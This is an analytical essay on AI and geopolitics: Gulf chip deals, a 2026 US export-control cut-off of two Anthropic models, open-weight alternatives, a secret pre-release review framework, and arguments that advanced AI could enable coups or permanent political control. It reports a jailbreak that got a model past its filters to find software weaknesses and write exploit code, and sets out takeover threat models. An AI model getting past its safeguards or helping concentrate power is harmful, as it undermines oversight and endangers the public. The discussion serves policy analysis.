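The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 also showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. Gulf states bore most of Iran's retaliation. In early March, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and damaged a third site in Bahrain, which disrupted cloud services in the region.

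The danger gives American companies a reason to keep their most valuable work elsewhere or copy it to other sites. It also increases the two governments' need for American air defence, and so their dependence on the United States, which supplies their chips too. An enrichment plant would be an even more sensitive target. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran might bomb a Saudi one.

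### What energy, money and rival suppliers bought

Gulf governments can offer the United States cheap energy and quick site approval at a time when American data centres wait years for a grid connection. The UAE accepted American conditions to get its reactors at Barakah, and they now help it attract American chips, because the developers of the Abu Dhabi campus plan to use nuclear power along with gas and solar.

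Both countries also have money to invest. At the November 2025 summit, Saudi Arabia raised its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. That is close to Saudi Arabia's annual economic output, so the kingdom is unlikely to invest the full amount soon. The UAE had promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. MGX, an Emirati investment company, was one of the first backers of OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

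Much of the difference between the nuclear and AI terms comes from whether the buyers had other suppliers. Saudi Arabia had four foreign companies to approach for its reactors, none of them American, and it could wait. It held its position on enrichment until Washington changed its own. The Atlantic Council's *Experts react* notes that Saudi Arabia appears to have won better terms than the UAE and dozens of other partners. Neither country had a comparable alternative for AI chips, because Huawei has so few to export, so both accepted limits on Chinese equipment.

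In 2009 the United States obtained a lasting promise from the UAE about how it would use nuclear technology, but did not win the reactor contract. Saudi Arabia has made a weaker promise, but has given the United States a preference for American companies and a say over enrichment. The chip deals restrict which partners the two countries may choose, not which AI systems they may build, and the United States has to renew the restriction with each licence. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough to export, the Gulf states will be able to bargain over AI as Saudi Arabia has bargained over reactors.

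## The June 2026 cut-off of two American AI models

Imported chips keep working after deliveries stop, but customers can immediately lose access to an AI model that runs on its developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic. Within hours Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers, including Americans. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The immediate harm was probably small, because the models had been out for only three days when they were withdrawn and older ones stayed available. But foreign governments now knew that the U.S. government could cut off an American AI service within hours, and some began to consider downloadable models more seriously.

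### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave only a small group of partners access to the model for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under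 section 3(c), none of this gave officials the authority to require a licence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests resembling cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, "whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern.

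### Why the order reached everyone

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

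The government has not published the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it in detail. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking ability gave some factual support for applying the regulation, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

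The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule normally exempts permanent residents. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American AI companies as high as 70 percent. The order would have affected a smaller share, since many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents.

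An online service can't easily apply a rule about nationality. An account usually records an email address, a means of payment and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. A Canadian can log in from Boston, and one company account may serve thousands of employees from dozens of countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged on, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off access for everyone.

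It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the parameters never leave the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

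Rozenshtein saw a possible way around this. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so it might also cover a model's answers if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive.

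### The disputed safeguard failure

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

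The government did not set out its case in detail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version, which Rozenshtein summarised. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

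Anthropic's own description of its models partly supports this concern. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added, so a serious failure of the filters would give the public something close to Mythos. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had itself supplied the legal grounds for the order by describing its product as a munition.

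Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked routine defensive work but none of the abilities that made Mythos special. Before the release, American and British government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

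If the comparison is right, the order denied foreign attackers very little, because they could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The government has released no evidence of a worse failure. Based on the public evidence, the fault justified a prompt repair much more clearly than a worldwide ban.

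Some critics suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then named it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But two weeks later the government also restricted a release by OpenAI, so its worries were not only about Anthropic. This time it made a request instead of giving an order.

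### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards became available again first, probably because its users were a few American organisations that officials could check.

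Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

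OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

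| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations | Selected partners |
| From 1 July | General public | Selected American organisations, with wider access under discussion | Selected partners, until the government reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July |

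The cut-off worked as pressure on Anthropic within three weeks. Washington wanted nothing from Anthropic's foreign customers, so they could not bargain for their access. India, by contrast, could have ended the Tarapur dispute by accepting inspections.

### Reactions in Europe and Britain

Anthropic said the order affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Most could switch at once to an older Anthropic model or to one of OpenAI's, and few businesses had probably come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. Cybersecurity companies had more to lose. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order took away defenders' strongest tools while China's tools were improving, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

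G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron said that "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if somebody could switch them off overnight. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, although Britain is a close ally and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

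Europe could not act on Macron's warning quickly. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, said Europe had less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure. He called for more data centres, chip factories and power supplies, all of which take years to build.

The order also undercut the American AI Exports Program, whose first application deadline was 30 June. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to remove the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that it no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Another industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against national security. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer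 thought the order might be a one-off, though companies would still have to plan for losing part of a package. Many companies still applied by the deadline, so the order did not scare off sellers, but the applications don't show how buyers reacted.

### The open-weight releases that followed

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Japan's Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

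Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three releases as responses to the order. Sakana's slogan clearly was a response. But Z.ai cannot have trained a leading model overnight, so the order can only have affected when Z.ai released the model and how Z.ai advertised it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite data from OpenRouter as longer-term evidence of substitution. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection, and it counts traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of this traffic in late 2024, and in 2026 they reached about 61 percent of usage "among the top models".

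OpenRouter's customers can change models with almost no effort, so the figures are a good sign of what developers choose when nothing ties them to a supplier. They say much less about AI use as a whole:

- The 61 percent covers only the top models. If those carried 70 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, the Chinese models among them would have about 43 percent of the total.
- People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly do not appear in the figures, and neither do those who run a downloaded model on their own machines. The first gap makes American models look weaker than they are, and the second does the same to open-weight ones.
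- Tokens measure volume. A cheap model that sorts millions of documents can outweigh an expensive one that a bank relies on for its most difficult work.
- The count does not separate foreign users from American ones, who may have chosen Chinese models for their price.

The rise began long before June 2026, which shows that a usable alternative already existed when the order came. The rise cannot show that the order drove customers away, and Graylin and Rosenwasser give no before-and-after figures that might.

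### What a downloaded model still needs

No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. The country still needs chips to run it, but a small number can be enough for the most important uses. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it could run one copy with a little room left for users' requests. A ministry or a hospital group could manage with a few such servers, but serving a whole population would take thousands.

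Existing chips last for years, so a ban on new chips would limit how widely a country could use its model but would not stop the model from working. A downloaded model and a stock of chips would give the country time to look for other suppliers. A country that rents its chips from an American cloud company would have much less protection, because the company could close its account.

Access to later versions is harder to guarantee, because the developer can stop publishing its models or keep the best ones for paying customers. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, both countries could keep using and adapting the one they have, but it would slowly fall behind newer models. An ageing model would still be good enough to translate documents, but it would be a poor defence against attackers with newer ones. Mythos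 5 had no equal in cyberdefence.

Open-weight models thus protect a country well against a sudden cut-off but poorly against a long one. For now, they also replace part of the dependence on the United States with dependence on China. That dependence is looser, because a Chinese company can withhold future models but cannot take back the ones it has already released.

### The unpublished access framework

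The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August and went through it with selected companies three days later. It has not published the text, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the main terms, citing people who attended the meetings. The framework covers closed models that are among the most capable available and pose a risk to national security, but it defines neither condition clearly. Several offices share the 30-day review, during which a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

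The framework leaves out open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering including them. For now, foreign customers worried about American reviews have another reason to prefer open models, and American developers have a reason to publish them. Reviewing open models before release would remove that advantage for American developers but not for Chinese ones.

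The NSA's tests and the threshold for including a model are classified, but the framework itself is not. An official told The Next Web that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller companies complained they could hardly volunteer for a process they had not seen, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

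The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

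### Whether it amounts to licensing

In law, the United States has no licensing system for AI models. Congress has not created one, and section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any intention to do so. A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* read the disclaimer as ruling out an AI equivalent of the agency that approves new medicines, but noted that the order creates the kind of government test that a compulsory system would need.

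Critics with very different politics think the disclaimer no longer describes what happens. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Adam Conner reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. Conner accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but argues that it served as a threat to every other developer and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in name. Secretary Lutnick's own words support this argument. When the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

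The critics have the better case about how the system works in practice. A company may legally release a model without a review, but it now knows that the government can withdraw the model the same week. The arrangement lacks the protection that a licence normally gives its holder. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 before the release but still lost the model. A licence under a proper statute would come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block dangerous models if it follows such a process.

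Foreign customers know even less than American developers. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. Britain could not get an exemption in June, and it cannot tell from any published rule whether it could get one next time.

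## Can control of a technology become permanent?

India found other suppliers of reactor fuel, Hungary is reviewing its Russian contract, and Anthropic's models came back within three weeks. None of these suppliers had permanent power over its customers. Some researchers nevertheless think that advanced AI could give a state, a company or a few people control that nobody could later undo. This political lock-in would go much further than technological lock-in, the familiar tendency of a technology to keep an early lead. Reactors are a good example of technological lock-in, but the American makers of the winning design lost their dominance even though the design lasted. The argument that AI could make political control permanent depends mainly on the possibility that AI could speed up its own development and replace the soldiers and officials every ruler needs, neither of which a reactor or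 bomb could do.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

The standard model of technological lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from its use.

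Suppose B's supporters value it 4 units more than A when neither has any users, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units to a technology's value. B's supporters will choose A once it leads by more than 8 adopters, because that lead is worth more than 4 units to them. After that, both groups choose A, and its lead grows with every purchase. If A's supporters prefer it by only 2 units, they will choose B once it leads by more than 4 adopters.

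A wins if it gets 9 purchases ahead, and B wins if it gets 5 ahead. Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A therefore has a 5 in 14 chance of winning, or about 36 percent, and the contest lasts 45 purchases on average. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate these odds but could not predict the winner.

Intervening early costs less than intervening later. When A is 9 ahead, B's former supporters gain only half a unit by choosing A, so a subsidy for B of just over half a unit would win them back. After another 100 purchases, A is 109 ahead and the subsidy would have to exceed 50 units.

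Lock-in requires that a technology keep improving as more people adopt it. An earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), contrasts this with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Technologies of that kind share the market, and two technologies whose improvements eventually run out can share it too. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, which is not true of reactors or AI chips.

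### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applied the theory to the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Most of the world's power reactors are of this type. In the first years of civil nuclear power, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Britain and France were building them, while Canada was developing its heavy-water design.

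Cowan traced the outcome largely to the U.S. Navy, which chose light water for submarines and paid for much of its early development. Power companies needed cheap electricity rather than the compact reactor a submarine requires, but light water already had a long head start when they began buying reactors. The first large American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, came out of the naval programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, and gained still more experience. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water in 1969.

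The success of light-water reactors gave countries that could enrich uranium power over those that could not, because these reactors need enriched fuel. India's light-water reactors at Tarapur therefore depended on American fuel, unlike its heavy-water reactors.

However, the American companies did not keep the market they had created. Russia's VVER-1200 and South Korea's APR1400 are also light-water reactors, so a country can be committed to light water for a century and still choose among suppliers from several countries. Westinghouse's hold over Korean exports comes from its legal rights and American export law, and the design's popularity alone would not have created it.

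### Whether the wrong technology won

Cowan described light-water reactors as a technology considered inferior to its rivals. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists are too quick to draw this kind of conclusion. They accepted that early choices often have lasting effects. Some of these choices do no harm because the alternatives were equally good. Others later look like mistakes, though nobody could have known better at the time. In their view, a market has failed only if people knew of a better option that they could feasibly have reached and still did not take it. They thought this was hard to demonstrate in any real case.

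Liebowitz and Margolis's main reason is that technologies have owners. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gains 10 units from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B becomes better than A once enough people use it. B's owner could foresee this, sell cheaply to early buyers and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that, with 100 expected buyers, A's owner could afford to spend up to 1,450 units on attracting them, and B's owner up to 2,090. They also pointed to home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months because VHS tapes recorded for longer.

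The objection is a good one for reactors, because no rival design received as much development as light water, so nobody can say how well one would have done. It is less convincing as a defence of how light water was chosen, because the Navy was not looking for the best power station and the manufacturers who sold at a loss were subsidising the technology that already led.

Most AI developers are used to Nvidia's software, which makes other chips less attractive. Google has nevertheless moved most of its computing to chips it designed. A buyer with enough money can pay to leave a locked-in technology, unless someone has the power to forbid it.

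### The argument for permanent political control

The argument that AI could remove that freedom has five premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI greatly increases the power of whoever controls it.
2. A lead in AI feeds on itself, because AI can do AI research.
3. The leader can prevent others from catching up.
4. AI can replace the people whose cooperation rulers need.
5. AI can preserve a ruler's goals, and enforce rules based on them, for very long periods.

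Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defended the last of these in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people can. The research organisation Forethought has published the fullest versions of the others, including *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about a third. Some routes to power do not require all five. A group could seize one country without leading the world in AI, but its rule would be permanent only if other countries could not end it.

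### What the atomic monopoly was worth

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The bomb brought it little control over other countries, though few inventions have raised a country's destructive power so suddenly. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs when the blockade began in mid-1948. It could have used them to destroy Soviet cities, but not to occupy a country or run its government.

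AI would be far more useful than nuclear weapons to someone who wanted to rule, so the bomb is a poor guide to how much power AI could bring. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is already close to that level in hacking. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such systems, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. A government could also use AI every day in peacetime to watch opponents and produce propaganda.

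The history of nuclear weapons is also a poor guide to what happens to the country in second place. The Soviet Union needed only enough bombs to deter an attack, so it could be fairly safe with a much smaller arsenal than the American one. A country with a slightly worse AI system than its rival might have much less protection, for example if the rival's system could find weaknesses in the country's computers that the country could not find itself.

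### Whether a lead grows by itself

Unlike a nuclear bomb, an AI system can help researchers build a better successor. Forethought expects that the first developer to automate AI research could quickly move far ahead, because each improvement would speed up the next.

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. How much faster this makes their research depends on how much of the work AI has not sped up. If AI does half the work of a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 55 percent of the original time, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, progress would only be twice as fast. If AI can do 90 percent of the work ten times faster, progress is 5.3 times as fast. Training runs may keep the share that AI doesn't speed up large, because they occupy scarce chips for weeks however quickly someone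 designs them. But better AI might find ways to learn as much from fewer runs.

Forethought forecasts this feedback loop but does not measure how strong it is today. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an earlier study of the economic effects, found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that machines could not do might hold back overall growth.

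If a lead in AI already did much to extend itself, the leading developers should be pulling away from the rest. Epoch AI once estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. That difference is too small to show much, and developers who are behind can also use AI in their research. But the leaders' advantage can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. If research became twice as fast, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as eight months do now.

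Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) extends the idea to whole economies. Today a country can use its income to build more machines, but it cannot quickly add workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could add labour by building more of them, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. In Forethought's formula, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k sets the speed of growth.

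The table applies the formula to two economies that do not trade or copy each other. The larger starts with 60 percent of total output and a growth rate of 6 percent a year, while the smaller starts with a growth rate of 4 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
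| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93 percent |

If both economies grew at the same steady rate, the larger one's share would stay at 60 percent. In the formula, the larger economy's output becomes infinite before the end of the 17th year, so no real economy could follow the formula for long. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

### Keeping others behind

American leaders tried to keep the bomb secret, and the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put atomic energy under international ownership, failed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. It took four, with the help of spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

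The American monopoly on commercial enrichment lasted longer but also ended. Until the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium used in non-communist countries' power stations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to build their own centrifuge plants, France organised a rival group, and the Soviet Union began selling to western Europe. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, which gave customers another reason to look elsewhere. Most of the countries that broke the monopoly were American allies that did not want to depend on one seller, and the United States did not try to stop them by force.

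A leading AI developer would have trouble keeping its methods secret too. Forethought lists several ways they can spread. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, a published graph of the results made it easier for others to build similar models. Customers can train their own models on the answers they get. Rivals can also send spies, hack computers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

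The short gap between open and closed models is evidence that copying and independent discovery work quickly, though the estimate of four months is probably too low. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in hacking. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. Companies also use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, so comparisons with released models understate the gap. Even so, the followers seem much closer to the leaders than the Soviet Union was to the United States in 1945.

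The nuclear record is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, theft could help a rival more. After stealing the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build huge plants to make plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it, so a single theft could close most of the gap, though the leader may have a better model by the following month. Second, secrecy could become easier if AI systems replaced most of a company's researchers, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

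Besides keeping secrets, a leader in AI might buy up chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for restrictions on them, according to Forethought. Controlling chips is probably the best way to keep rivals behind, because a rival can copy software in hours but needs years to learn how to make the machines that print chips. The United States already restricts China's access to chips.

Energy and materials limit the leader as well. American data centres already face long waits for power and depend on foreign factories for chips. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would also be outside the country with the best AI. Forethought gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to use their machines to build robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more there. The American government could ban the sale of such AI services abroad, but American companies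 would lose income and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors.

Forethought considers this spread of technology the most serious objection to its argument. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Current American policy, which restricts some AI exports and promotes others, is far from such an effort.

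### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought warns that AI could free leaders from depending on people who can refuse to cooperate. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers could take orders from one person, and AI systems could do the work of officials who resigned or workers who went on strike. A coup could succeed before the armed forces were fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when other units stayed out of it.

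Nuclear weapons gave a few people more control over decisions about war, but leaders still depend on many others. Crews maintain and launch the missiles, and a ruler cannot use a nuclear weapon to collect taxes or guard a radio station. The nuclear record therefore contains almost no evidence on whether a technology could let leaders do without people.

The obvious defence is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Forethought accepts that armed forces will be cautious and will face pressure to make their systems obey the law. But it points out that a head of state often has legal command of the armed forces, and that courts and officials may disagree about the law in a constitutional crisis. An AI system that always deferred to the commander would be dangerous, but an army would find it hard to accept one that often refused. Governments at war might also put such systems into service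 before deciding when they should refuse orders.

This premise depends on capable robots and armed forces willing to rely on them, so it may become true later than the others. A leader could benefit sooner from AI that watches opponents and replaces disloyal officials. The leader would still need some supporters, but would have fewer to keep satisfied.

### Goals that outlast their owners

Dictatorships often change when the dictator dies. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could end this source of change. They claim that an institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it started with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

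Part of the argument is that computers can store data reliably by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a million. With more copies and frequent checks, the risk becomes negligible.

Keeping the words of a rule is much easier than keeping its meaning. Americans have preserved the text of their constitution exactly, but judges have changed how they apply it. One proposal is for an institution to store the AI systems that interpret its goals along with the goals. If later systems began to drift, the institution could restart an original copy and ask how it would decide.

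This would work only if developers could first build AI that reliably pursued the intended goals, and current methods for doing so are imperfect. Copies would preserve any flaw in the original. The premise also depends on the earlier ones, because accurate copies do not protect against a stronger rival. Finnveden and his co-authors make it plausible that a dominant power could stay unchanged for a very long time, but they do not show that any power will become dominant.

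Forethought describes another way a temporary lead could last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead for a few decades might claim most of the energy and materials in the rest of the solar system, and keep that advantage after others had learned everything it knew. It is unclear whether the country could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of the world economy, since other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

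### A state, a company or a few people

Control by a state, a company and a small group would come about differently, and people would have different chances of ending it.

A state would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with one another and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar change could take the United States to about 70 percent. That figure makes sense if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so they could try to outgrow authoritarian countries as a group. Members might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal countries outgrew the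 other 49, a majority of the 51 could then do the same to the rest of the group.

If a democracy became dominant, its voters could still change how it used its power, as Hungarians did when they replaced Orbán, but people in other countries could not vote in its elections.

A company would face a harder task, because it would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. Forethought puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year once AGI exists. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, during which others could develop equally good AI. According to a later Forethought note, faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might by then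 have improved well beyond AGI.

Governments would probably intervene before then, as the U.S. government did with Anthropic in June 2026. A government can intervene as long as it can reach the company's staff and computers and does not depend on the company's AI to defend itself.

Control by a small group is the most worrying possibility, because the group could start from inside a government or company that already leads. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading developers, and security rules and automation could leave only a few executives or officials with full access within each developer.

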